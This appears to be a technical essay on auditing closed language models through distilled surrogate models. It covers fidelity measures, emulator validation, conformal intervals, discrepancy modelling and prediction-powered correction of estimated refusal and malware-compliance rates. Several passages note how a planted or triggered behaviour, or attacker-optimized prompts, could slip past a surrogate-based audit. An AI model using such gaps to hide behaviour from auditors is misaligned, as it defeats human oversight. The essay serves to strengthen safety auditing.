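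The KL divergence limits how much any rate can differ between the copy and the original. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so if the divergence averages 0.02 per answer, no rate differs by more than 10 percentage points. But an outside auditor usually can't calculate the divergence, and it adds up over the tokens of an answer. At 0.001 per token, the divergence for a 500-token answer reaches 0.5, and the limit rises to 50 percentage points.

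### How well judges can spot a distilled model

Hasan applied these measures to two pairs of open models, with the larger model in each pair standing in for the closed original. Both originals had 3 billion parameters, while the Qwen surrogate had 0.5 billion and the Llama surrogate 1 billion. Hasan used 4,000 of the 5,000 probe prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. Hasan also tested each surrogate's base model, which shows how much of the match existed before distillation.

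| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity, Qwen | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Semantic similarity, Llama | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| DistilBERT judge's advantage, Qwen | 0.278 | 0.098 |
| DistilBERT judge's advantage, Llama | 0.149 | 0.045 |
| Pairwise judge's advantage, Qwen | 0.158 | 0.081 |

Most of the semantic similarity existed before the surrogates were trained on the originals' answers. Distillation made the models much harder to tell apart, but an advantage of 0.098 means that at least one property still appeared about 20 percentage points more often in the answers of one model than the other, when comparing the Qwen surrogate with its original. The judge relied on that property to tell them apart, and it may be unrelated to safety.

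The pairwise judge, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, saw both answers to a prompt and picked the one it thought the original had written. Such judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so Hasan ran each comparison in both orders and kept only those where the judge picked the same answer twice. That left 64% of the comparisons before distillation and 53% after. If the discarded comparisons are counted as random guesses, the advantage over the whole test set falls to about 0.10 before distillation and 0.04 after. These are lower bounds, and a stronger judge might well do better.

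The pairwise judge was best at telling the copy from the original on prompts about style and format, prompts with typos or other noise, technical questions and coding. It was close to chance on prompts near the boundary of what a model should refuse, where a safety auditor would want the two to be hard to tell apart. For Qwen, however, boundary prompts were the best category for a trained judge that saw one answer at a time, with an accuracy of 58.3%. The test set had only 120 such prompts, so either result could be partly noise. From reading examples, Hasan judged that refusals and safety caveats were less stable than the meaning of the answers.

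Sending the original eight times as many queries barely improved the Qwen surrogate's match on refusals, the behaviour a safety auditor would care about most. With 500 training prompts, the two models agreed on whether to refuse or give a similarly guarded answer 86.1% of the time. With 4,000 prompts, agreement was 87.6%, although semantic similarity had risen from 0.834 to 0.863.

Targeting the prompts on which the models disagreed didn't help either. With 4,000 prompts, every selection method gave a similarity between 0.860 and 0.863. Hasan suggests that selecting for disagreement may concentrate the queries on outliers and reduce coverage.

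### Why surrogates fall short

Stanton and colleagues found in 2021 that making a surrogate larger often doesn't make it match the original closely. They worked mostly with image classifiers and gave the surrogate the original's full probabilities and, in many of the experiments, the same architecture, so an exact copy was possible in principle. The surrogate of a small network that read handwritten digits agreed with the original on more than 99% of new images. With a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. The surrogate of a film review classifier agreed with the original on 86% of reviews, though it only had to decide whether each was positive or negative.

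They considered two main explanations. The first is *identifiability*, meaning that many different surrogates may fit the original's outputs on the training inputs, but only some match it on other inputs. If this were the main problem, more varied training inputs should fix it. The researchers tried rotated, recoloured and blended images, among others. The best of these produced 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops.

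The other explanation is *optimization*: training fails to find a surrogate that matches the original even on the training inputs. The evidence for this was stronger. In one experiment, a surrogate agreed with its original on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. Stanton and colleagues then started the surrogate from a blend of the original's finished weights and random ones. When the original's share was 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. At 25% or less, training got stuck at a worse solution. Starting the surrogate from the same random weights as the original made no difference.

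An outside auditor can't start the copy from a closed model's finished weights. But the auditor can tell whether the training or the set of prompts is the bigger problem by measuring how closely the copy agrees with the original on both the training prompts and new ones. If agreement is low on both, more queries to the original may not help until the training improves. If agreement is high on the training prompts but low on new ones, the auditor probably needs more prompts, or different ones.

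Stanton and colleagues also tested how much of the agreement came from distilling that particular original. They trained a control student in the same way on the outputs of a different, independently trained original. The control often agreed with the first original nearly as well as the real surrogate did, so much of the agreement came from all the models being reasonably good at the same task. An auditor could run a similar control by fine-tuning the same base model on another chatbot's answers to the same prompts. If this control predicts the closed model's refusals as well as the surrogate does, the surrogate has learned little about refusals that is specific to the closed model.

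*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) qualifies these findings. It varied the amount of training data and compared each surrogate with a model trained on the same inputs with the correct labels. The more a surrogate's agreement with the original exceeded the comparison model's, the more accurate the surrogate tended to be. This suggests that distillation helps surrogates largely because they come to resemble the original, which Stanton and colleagues had left in doubt, although agreement always fell short of 100%.

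The link between a surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the original looks weaker in language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smallest models' average performance by up to 10%, but on most of the mathematics and common-sense tests, the more accurate surrogates did not agree significantly more with their originals. On one set of arithmetic problems, accuracy and agreement were negatively correlated (−0.63). More accurate surrogates also did not follow reasoning steps more similar to the originals', which matters for claims about why a model behaves as it does.

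### When the scores match but the audit result doesn't

Even a surrogate that passes a general test of fidelity may give the wrong answer to the auditor's question. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in a fairness audit of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. They had biased the classifier by flipping some of its training labels for comments about marginalized groups. The audit measured how often the classifier scored a toxic comment above a harmless one, and compared this rate between comments about two groups. For the biased classifier, the rates differed by about 0.14.

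The researchers trained a surrogate on the classifier's scores and compared the two as the number of queries grew. After a few hundred queries, the surrogate's scores agreed closely with the classifier's, but its estimate of the difference between groups became reliable only after roughly 500 to 750. With fewer queries, it often got the direction of the difference right but the size badly wrong, so it might have supported a claim that the classifier works worse for one group, but not a claim about how much worse.

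The delay makes sense because the audited quantity depends on the order of the scores within each group. If the original gives a toxic comment 0.51 and a harmless one 0.50, a surrogate that is off by only 0.01 on each can reverse them. If such reversals happen more often in one group than in the other, the surrogate gets the disparity wrong even though its average error is tiny. An auditor should therefore test a surrogate on the quantity the audit will report, using answers from the original that were not used in training.

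Hartmann and colleagues train two surrogates rather than using one as a stand-in for the classifier. Both fit the scores collected so far, but one has the largest disparity the method can find and the other has the smallest. The true disparity should lie between the two, and the method next queries the comments on which they disagree most. It took 144 queries on average to estimate the disparity to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. Choosing queries by disagreement worked much better here than in Hasan's experiments, perhaps because the queries only had to estimate one number rather than improve a copy of the whole model. The audit also finished well before a single surrogate would have been accurate enough to replace the classifier.

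## How emulators are validated, and what carries over

An auditor still has to decide when a surrogate is good enough to use in place of the original. *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators* (Bastos and O'Hagan, 2009) sets out a procedure for checking emulators, and *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) still refers readers to it. Much of the procedure relies on the emulator's estimate of its own error, which a distilled language model doesn't provide.

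### How a Gaussian process emulator predicts

A Gaussian process emulator gives two numbers for every input. The mean is its best guess at the simulator's output, and the variance measures how far off that guess is likely to be. Both come from an assumption that similar inputs give similar outputs. In a common version, the correlation between the outputs at inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$c(x,x') = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{x-x'}{\delta}\right)^2\right],$$

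where the correlation length $\delta$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance.

*Example*, in the documentation for the emulation package mogp-emulator, works through a small case. The simulator is a simple climate model that takes the solar constant, the strength of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and outputs the average temperature of the upper ocean. Fitting the emulator to six runs, at solar constants from 1100 to 1300, gives a straight-line trend, a correlation length of 50, and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 9.64 degrees around the trend.

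The variance is easiest to understand with a single run, at $x_1$, and a trend that the modeller already knows. It is then

$$v(x) = \sigma^2\left[1 - c(x,x_1)^2\right].$$

At 10 units from the run, the emulator's standard deviation is 2.7 degrees. At 50 units it is 9.0 degrees, so the run provides almost no information about the output there. With several runs, the variance is zero at each run and grows between them.

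### Testing the emulator on new runs

In the climate example, the modeller tests the emulator on three new runs:

| Solar constant | Simulator's output | Emulator's mean | Emulator's standard deviation | Standardised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | −48.16 | −48.83 | 1.38 | 0.49 |
| 1160 | −39.63 | −35.67 | 1.34 | −2.96 |
| 1250 | −3.14 | −3.11 | 0.98 | −0.03 |

The *standardised error* is the observed output minus the predicted mean, divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the emulator's uncertainty estimates are accurate, about 95% of these errors should lie between −2 and 2. The error at 1160 is well outside this range.

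The errors at different inputs are not independent, however. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes this into account:

$$M = (y-m)^{\mathsf T}\, V^{-1} (y-m).$$

Here $y$ lists the simulator's outputs, $m$ the emulator's means, and $V$ the emulator's variances and covariances. For a valid emulator, $M$ should be close to 3, the number of new runs, but here it is 26.6. If the errors were independent, $M$ would be the sum of the squared standardised errors, about 9. $M$ is larger than that because the emulator's covariances imply that a miss as large as the one at 1160 should come with noticeable misses at the other two inputs, and those predictions were nearly right.

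The modeller adds the three runs to the training data, refits the emulator and tests it on three new runs. The standardised errors are now −0.73, −1.74 and 0.79, and $M$ is 6.17, which is within one standard deviation of 3. One prediction is off by 3.3 degrees, not much better than the 4.0-degree miss that failed before, but the emulator passes because it gave that prediction a larger standard deviation. The diagnostics test whether the emulator's stated uncertainty fits its actual errors, so a modeller who needed predictions accurate to one degree would still have to reject it.

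Coverage, the share of new outputs that fall inside their predicted intervals, is easier to interpret but can miss problems. In one of Bastos and O'Hagan's examples, 23 of 25 new outputs fell inside their 95% intervals, close to the expected share, but $M$ was 70 when it should have been about 25. The emulator was poor in a region with very few training runs.

When an emulator fails, the pattern of errors suggests why:

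| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One isolated large error | The simulator behaves unusually near that input |
| Errors of the same sign across a region | The emulator's trend is wrong there |
| Large errors close to training runs | The correlation length is too long, so nearby runs have too much influence |
| Large errors everywhere | The emulator underestimates its variance |
| Very small errors everywhere | The emulator overestimates its variance |

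Jackson, Vernon and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding hormonal crosstalk in Arabidopsis root development via Emulation and History Matching* that large errors can also mean the simulator is erratic and needs many more runs.

Bastos and O'Hagan used these patterns to repair an emulator of how a plant canopy reflects light. Only 80 of 100 new outputs fell inside the emulator's 95% intervals. Plots of the errors against each input showed that the simulator behaved differently once one input passed 700. They couldn't run the simulator again, so they moved half of the validation runs into the training data. They also gave the emulator a more flexible trend and put the output on a log scale. After these changes, 94% of the outputs in the other half fell inside the intervals.

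Passing every diagnostic test doesn't prove that an emulator is valid, and mogp-emulator warns that later use may still uncover problems. The validation inputs have to cover the whole region where the modeller plans to use the emulator. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of how to choose them recommends some inputs close to the training runs and others far from them, and tentatively suggests at least three validation inputs for each input variable.

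### Simulators that give a different answer each time

The procedure above assumes that a simulator always gives the same output for the same input. Language models are more like stochastic simulators, such as epidemic models, whose output varies from run to run.

Baker and colleagues show how the standard checks can fail when the function being emulated is noisy. They deliberately chose a bad emulator, one that got the average output wrong and overestimated the noise. They tested it on 50 runs, each at a different input, and the usual plots showed nothing clearly wrong. The overestimated noise hid the errors in the average, because dividing an error by too large a standard deviation makes the standardised error too small.

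They then spent the same 50 runs differently, on ten inputs with five runs at each. Repeated runs let a modeller check the mean without trusting the emulator's estimate of the noise. For $r$ runs at one input with average $\bar y$ and standard deviation $S$, the modeller calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar y - m}{S/\sqrt{r}}$$

and compares it with a t distribution, after allowing for the emulator's uncertainty about the mean. Two of the ten averages fell outside their 95% ranges, one of them far outside. A separate check compared the spread of the five runs with the predicted spread, and the emulator had predicted too much in nine cases out of ten.

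Baker and colleagues recommend ten validation inputs per input variable, with four runs at each. With enough repeated runs, though, every emulator will fail, because no estimate of the standard deviation is exactly right. They therefore set a tolerance in advance, and in their examples they accept an estimate within 20% of the true value.

Whether an error in the spread matters depends on what the emulator is for. Baker and colleagues found that an emulator of a hospital's energy use under random weather had an adequate mean but clearly underestimated the spread at 8 of 50 inputs. It would be good enough for estimating the average energy bill, but not for estimating how high the bill could be in a bad year.

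Similarly, whether an audit needs to check the spread of scores as well as the average depends on how answers are graded. If a grader labels each answer "complied" or "refused", the compliance rate $p$ also determines the variance, $p(1-p)$, so there is no separate spread to check. But if the grader scores harm from 0 to 10, an average of 2 could mean that every answer scores 2, or that one in five scores 10 and the rest score 0.

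Sampling each request several times matters even for yes-or-no labels. Suppose the original complies half the time with each of 100 requests, while the surrogate always complies with 50 of them and always refuses the other 50. With one answer per request, each model complies about 50 times, and they agree on about 50 requests. A second set of answers from the original would also agree with its first set on about 50, so the surrogate looks like a perfect copy. Five answers per request would expose the difference, because the original would usually give a mix of answers to the same request and the surrogate never would.

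Such inconsistency is common. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that classifying prompts as safe or unsafe from a single answer each got 7.6% of them wrong. Refusals still flipped at a temperature of 0, though less often than at 1.0 (7.8% against 19.4%), and an auditor may not be able to set a closed model's temperature.

### A validation protocol for surrogates

An auditor could adapt the procedure as follows:

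1. Before seeing any results, write down the audit claim, the quantity to measure, and the largest error that the claim can tolerate.
2. Draw validation prompts at random from the population that the audit is about, and keep them and their close paraphrases out of the training data.
3. Send each prompt to both models several times, with the same system prompt and settings and at about the same date. Have one grader label all the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
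4. Compare the models overall and in each category that matters, such as each language or type of request.
5. If the surrogate fails, retrain it, with the validation answers added if they help, and test it again on new prompts.

Suppose the claim is that the original complies with fewer than 5% of malware requests. The surrogate complies with 2%, and the auditor decides to tolerate an error of 2 percentage points. The auditor collects five answers from each model to each of 400 requests. On average the original complies 0.6 points more often, and the difference has a standard deviation of 12 points across requests. The standard error is $12/\sqrt{400} = 0.6$ points, so the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −0.6 to 1.8 points. The whole interval lies within the tolerance, so the surrogate passes for this claim.

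The auditor should require the whole interval to lie within the tolerance. Emulator diagnostics usually look for evidence of a conflict and accept the emulator if there is none, which makes a test with few runs easy to pass. In the malware example, if the 400 requests fall into eight equal categories, the interval for each category is about 3.3 points either way, so no category could pass, even with a measured difference of zero. To match the full test's precision in every category, the auditor would need 3,200 requests and 16,000 answers from the original model.

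The category results can also expose errors that cancel in the overall rate, for example if the surrogate is too willing to comply in English and too reluctant in Portuguese. For individual requests, the auditor can estimate the squared gap between the two compliance rates. If the observed rates over $r$ answers are $\hat p$ for the original and $\hat q$ for the surrogate, the estimate is

$$(\hat p - \hat q)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p) + \hat q(1-\hat q)}{r-1}.$$

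The second term removes the part of the gap caused by sampling. Averaged over many requests, the result is close to zero for a perfect copy and 0.25 for the half-and-half surrogate described above.

The best way to divide the budget between prompts and repeats depends on the claim. For an average rate, adding prompts is better than adding repeats. For claims about particular prompts, *The Instability of Safety* advises at least three answers per prompt, and ten or more when a decision to deploy the model depends on the result. Even that many answers can miss occasional failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with five answers per prompt and uses prompt features to predict where more sampling will reveal failures that the first five missed.

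*Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* recommends testing an emulator on its final use as well as on its predictions. An auditor who plans to fine-tune the surrogate can usually test only its predictions, because testing the final use would require fine-tuning the original model for comparison.

### What does not carry over

Most importantly, a distilled language model doesn't provide a variance for its predictions of the original. It does give probabilities, but they describe how its own answers vary. If it refuses a request with probability 0.99, it doesn't follow that the original has a 99% chance of refusing. Without a predicted error for each prompt, the auditor can't calculate standardised errors or a Mahalanobis distance, and has no warning when the surrogate is unreliable. The protocol therefore needs a tolerance that the auditor chooses.

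There is also no natural measure of distance between prompts. A solar constant of 1160 is halfway between 1140 and 1180, but no prompt is halfway between two requests for malware, and changing one word can turn a refusal into an answer. Emulators can handle a few inputs that aren't numbers. Overstall and Woods (2016), in *Multivariate emulation of computer simulators*, emulated a disaster relief simulator with one such input, the location of the aid organisation's base. There were two possible locations, and the emulator compared them only by whether two runs used the same one. Prompts have far too many possible values for this approach.

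*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by emulating a model's scores instead of its text. It fits a Gaussian process to scores such as the severity of an unsafe answer, and treats two prompts as similar if their embeddings are similar or if earlier models tended to do well or badly on both. The method came within 1 percentage point of the true average score with 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods. An auditor who only wants a failure rate might do better with an emulator like this than with a distilled model, because the emulator also provides a variance.

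That variance is reliable, however, only if the new model's scores follow the same statistical pattern as those of earlier models, as Huang and colleagues assume. Their system gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three earlier models with a similar profile. But a model with an unusual planted behaviour might resemble earlier models on every benchmark and still break the assumption on the behaviour an auditor is testing for.

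Finally, a simulator outputs a number but a language model outputs text, so the auditor needs a grader, which will make mistakes. Mistakes it makes on both the closed model and the surrogate partly cancel in the comparison, but a grader that is more lenient towards one model's style can create a difference or hide one. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* checked its automated labels against 200 responses that one of its authors had scored without seeing the labels, and an auditor could do the same with answers from both models.

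### Ensembles of surrogates

To make up for the missing variance, an auditor could train several surrogates and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *AI-assisted modeling and Bayesian inference of unpolarized quark transverse momentum distributions* (2026) trains eight physics emulators this way, using their average where they nearly agree and a fallback where they don't. The auditor could similarly rely on the surrogates where they agree and send the other prompts to the original model.

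The trouble is that the surrogates may all be wrong in the same way. If $S$ surrogates comply with a request at rates $q_1, \dots, q_S$, with average $\bar q$, and the original complies at rate $p$, then

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}(q_s-p)^2 = (\bar q-p)^2 + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}(q_s-\bar q)^2.$$

The auditor can see the last term, the disagreement, but not the error that the surrogates share. If five surrogates comply at rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 3% and the original complies at 10%, the surrogates agree closely but are all off by at least 7 percentage points.

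*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) similarly splits the error of models that predict ordinary text into error the models share and error that shows up as disagreement between them. Both parts shrink as models get larger, but the shared error shrinks faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the total error. This helps auditors who can train large surrogates. However, models in the same experiments disagreed much less when they shared most of their training and separated only near the end. Surrogates fine-tuned from one base model on one set of answers are an extreme case of this, and will probably all miss a triggered behaviour that never appears in those answers.

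The easiest way to make an ensemble is to vary the random seed, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), LoRA versions of a medical image model that differed only in their seeds ranged from 52% to 92% accuracy on X-rays from a new source. On these X-rays, averaging the versions made the stated confidence no more reliable than a single model's, although it did help on X-rays from the familiar source. A user might at least have taken such a wide spread as a sign that something was wrong. Surrogates built from different base models and different samples of prompts should share fewer errors, but they will still share any gaps in the auditor's choice of prompts.

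### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction instead estimates the surrogate's error from its past errors. The auditor sets aside $n$ calibration prompts, measures the gap between the surrogate's and the original's compliance rates on each, and sorts the gaps from smallest to largest. For 90% intervals, the half-width is the gap in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. With 100 prompts, that is the 91st gap. If that gap is 20 percentage points and the surrogate complies with a new request 30% of the time, the interval for the original's compliance rate runs from 10% to 50%.

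The method doesn't require a theory of why the surrogate errs, but it assumes that the calibration prompts and the new prompt are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as with cards from a shuffled deck. This holds for prompts drawn at random from one population, but not for prompts that an attacker has optimized to defeat the safeguards, or if the provider updates the original model after calibration.

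Conformal correction can help even when an emulator provides its own intervals. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) tested neural emulators of four physical systems and found that the intervals were often too narrow. Coverage typically got worse when the emulators ran for 100 steps on their own predictions. This may be a concern for audits in which a surrogate carries on a long conversation or works through an agent task. Conformal correction improved the coverage.

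The guarantee of 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the auditor might have drawn, so coverage for the one set the auditor has may be lower. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives the distribution of the coverage for a single set. By its formula, a 90% interval based on 100 prompts will usually have a true coverage between 84% and 95%, and one based on 1,000 prompts between 88% and 92%. Coverage is also an average over prompts, so it can be high for English and low for Portuguese. Calibrating each category separately addresses this, but it leaves fewer prompts for each category and makes the coverage more variable.

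Rare failures are a harder problem. Suppose the two models behave identically on 990 of 1,000 calibration prompts, but on the other ten the original always writes malware and the surrogate always refuses. The 95% conformal interval then has a half-width of zero, because the 951st smallest gap is zero. The interval is valid, with about 99% coverage, but it misses all the failures the auditor was looking for.

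## Calibration, discrepancy and correcting the surrogate's result

A surrogate that fails its validation test may still be useful, because an auditor who has measured its error can correct for it. Statisticians have a model for doing this with imperfect simulators. They discuss it under the term "calibration," which AI researchers mostly use for something else.

### Two meanings of calibration

People who build simulators use "calibration" to mean adjusting a simulator's unknown parameters until its outputs fit real observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) use the word this way in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, and one of their examples is a release of radiation at Tomsk in Siberia. A modeller may not know how quickly the particles settled on the ground, and so tries different speeds until the predicted deposits resemble the measured ones.

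In machine learning, a model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. The calibration prompts used to build a conformal interval serve a similar purpose, since they help ensure that a 90% interval contains the true value about 90% of the time.

Training a surrogate is calibration in the first sense, because it fits the surrogate's parameters to the original's answers. It doesn't guarantee calibration in the second sense, because the surrogate's probabilities describe its own answers, not the original's. Even calibration in the second sense isn't enough for most purposes. If the original complies with 12% of malware requests, a program that predicts a 12% chance for every request is perfectly calibrated, but an auditor can't use it to identify which requests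 are dangerous.

### What happens when a modeller leaves out the discrepancy

Even with the best possible parameters, a simulator differs from the system it represents. Kennedy and O'Hagan therefore describe an observation $z$ at input $x$ as the sum of three terms:

$$z(x) = \eta(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\eta(x,\theta)$ is the simulator's output with parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is random measurement noise. The *discrepancy*, $\delta(x)$, is the systematic difference that remains after fitting. Modelers had usually fitted the parameters without such a term and then used the fitted simulator for prediction.

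O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows what goes wrong with an example from a 2014 paper he wrote with Jenný Brynjarsdóttir. A machine turns effort $x$ into work. In the simulator, work is simply $\beta x$, and the true efficiency $\beta$ is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort, so the work it actually does is $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$. A modeller who ignores the discrepancy fits a straight line to noisy measurements, here taken at efforts between 0.1 and 4:

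| Measurements | Estimated efficiency | Standard deviation | Distance from the true value, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |

More data make the modeller more certain of a wrong answer. With unlimited data, the estimate would settle at 0.565 with no stated uncertainty.

Adding a discrepancy term solves part of the problem. If the modeller represents $\delta(x)$ by a Gaussian process, predictions of the machine's work at efforts between 0 and 4 are good and improve with more data. The estimate of $\beta$ becomes much less certain, as it should, but in O'Hagan's example it still misses the true value because the data can't separate $\beta$ from $\delta(x)$. At an effort of 2, the machine does 1.18 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.12 fits that perfectly, and so does an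 efficiency of 0.60 with a discrepancy of −0.02. To choose between them, the modeller needs outside knowledge, for example that the work lost to friction is zero at zero effort and grows with effort.

A discrepancy can also look negligible until the modeller has the right data. Baker, Barbillon and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models*, describe a simulator of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia. Its discrepancy was almost zero when judged on the first 20 weeks of case reports, but reports up to week 42 showed that it kept predicting infections after the real epidemic had died out. Baker and colleagues note that strong evidence of a simulator's accuracy could justify ignoring the discrepancy, but that such evidence is rare.

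### What plays each role in an audit

So far the surrogate has resembled an emulator and the original a simulator. In Kennedy and O'Hagan's model, the surrogate is better compared to the simulator, and the original to the real system:

| Term | In physical modelling | In a surrogate audit |
|---|---|---|
| Observation $z(x)$ | A measurement of the real system | The grader's label for one answer from the original |
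| Simulator output $\eta(x,\theta)$ | The simulator's prediction | The surrogate's failure rate on the prompt |
| Parameters $\theta$ | Unknown quantities, such as the machine's efficiency | The surrogate's weights |
| Discrepancy $\delta(x)$ | What the simulator gets wrong after fitting | The original's failure rate on the prompt minus the surrogate's |
| Noise $\varepsilon$ | Measurement error | Chance in which answer the original happens to give, and random grading mistakes |

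The comparison with a simulator fits because more data may not remove a surrogate's error, as with the refusals in Hasan's experiments.

An auditor who only wants a failure rate has an easier job than the physicist in one respect. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, whose true values people want to know, from tuning parameters, which only have to make the model fit. For this auditor the surrogate's weights are tuning parameters, so it doesn't matter that many different sets of weights would fit the same answers. But if the auditor looks inside the surrogate for the reasons behind the original's behaviour, the weights have to be right for the same reason that $\beta$ did.

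An auditor who ignores the discrepancy between the surrogate and the original can report a precise but wrong failure rate. Suppose the original fails on 12% of malware requests by complying with them, and the surrogate fails on 10%. If the auditor runs the surrogate on 10,000 requests, the reported 95% interval will be about 9.4% to 10.6%. A million requests would narrow it to about 9.94% to 10.06%. Both intervals exclude the original's 12% rate, but the narrower one looks more authoritative.

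### Correcting the surrogate with paired prompts

To estimate an overall failure rate, the auditor needs to know only the average discrepancy across prompts. The auditor can estimate this from a fairly small number of *paired prompts*, which go to both models. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of this method for any machine-learning model whose predictions are plentiful but unreliable.

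Let $o_i$ be 1 if the original fails on prompt $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s_i$ be the same for the surrogate. With $N$ prompts for the surrogate alone and $n$ paired prompts, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (o_i - s_i).$$

The first term is the surrogate's failure rate and the second is the average discrepancy. If the surrogate fails on 10% of the 10,000 prompts, and the original fails 2 percentage points more often than the surrogate on the paired prompts, the corrected estimate is 12%.

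This estimate is unbiased however bad the surrogate is. On average, the first term equals the surrogate's true rate, and the second equals the original's true rate minus the surrogate's, so the surrogate's rate cancels and leaves the original's. For example, a useless surrogate that complies with everything has a rate of 100%. The difference on the paired prompts is then about −88 points, and the corrected estimate is again about 12%.

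The cancellation depends on how the auditor collects the data. Both sets of prompts have to be random samples from the same population, or the two surrogate rates won't be equal on average. The paired prompts also have to be new to the surrogate, or the correction will usually be too small. The auditor also has to use the same version of the original throughout.

Engineers arrived at the same formula by a different route, through *multifidelity* methods, which use a fast simulation to improve estimates from a slow one. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) starts from the slow model's average on a few inputs and adjusts it by the difference between the fast model's averages on many inputs and on those few. Apart from a weight on the adjustment, this is the same formula with its terms rearranged.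 Survey statisticians have also long used the formula, which they call the difference estimator.

### How much the correction gains

A poor surrogate doesn't bias the estimate but can make it imprecise. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(o-s)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{N}}.$$

With 500 direct tests and no surrogate, the standard error in the malware example would be $\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88/500}$, or 1.45 percentage points. Suppose the auditor also has a surrogate that disagrees with the original on 5% of prompts. If the original fails on 12% of prompts and the surrogate on 10%, then only the original fails on 3.5% and only the surrogate fails on 1.5%. The variance of the difference is $0.05 - 0.02^2 = 0.0496$, and adding 10,000 surrogate prompts to the 500 direct tests reduces the standard error to 1.04 points. Without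 the surrogate, the auditor would need about 976 direct tests to match that.

If the models disagree on 20% of prompts, the standard error rises to 2.02 points, and the auditor would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the surrogate and reporting the original's failure rate on the 500 paired prompts. Two models that failed independently at these rates would disagree on 19.6% of prompts, so 80% agreement is about what chance would produce. The surrogate's overall failure rate is roughly right, but its failures don't help predict which prompts make the original fail.

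Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the surrogate a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right).$$

A weight of 1 gives the earlier estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the surrogate. The best weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(o,s)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)},$$

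which the auditor can estimate from the same data. In the example it makes the following difference:

| Prompts on which the models disagree | Standard error with full weight | Best weight | Standard error with best weight | Direct tests that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04 points | 0.77 | 0.99 points | 1,073 |
| 10% | 1.44 points | 0.51 | 1.27 points | 650 |
| 20% | 2.02 points | about 0 | 1.45 points | 500 |

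If the auditor has enough paired prompts to estimate the weight well, including the surrogate makes the estimate essentially no worse. But this guarantee holds for large samples, and it is of little use when failures are so rare that the paired prompts contain only one or two.

The method has worked well where the predictions were good. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic used it to estimate the share of spiral galaxies in about 1.36 million images, combining a classifier's predictions for all the images with trusted labels for a sample. The intervals were much narrower than those from the labels alone. On satellite data about deforestation in the Amazon, with only 1,596 observations, the unweighted correction did worse than the labels alone once most of the observations had labels. The weighted version did better than both.

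A surrogate is valuable here because its scores correlate with the original's, even if they aren't close. If harm is graded from 0 to 10 and the surrogate's answers always score exactly 2 points higher than the original's, the surrogate never gives the right score, but one paired prompt is enough to correct it perfectly. Chaudhuri and Willcox add that the correlation has to hold for the quantity the analyst is estimating. If the audit counts an answer as a failure when its harm score exceeds 7, the two models have to exceed 7 on the same prompts. A high correlation between their scores doesn't ensure this, since most of it may come from prompts with scores far from 7.

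An auditor can use the same formulas to plan an audit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calculates how many trusted labels a study needs for a given number of predictions. It warns that researchers who treat predictions as trusted labels will collect too few real ones. Without a surrogate, an auditor would need 4,224 direct tests to reduce the standard error in the malware example to half a percentage point. With the 5% surrogate at full weight and 100,000 prompts to run it on, about 2,060 paired prompts would be enough.

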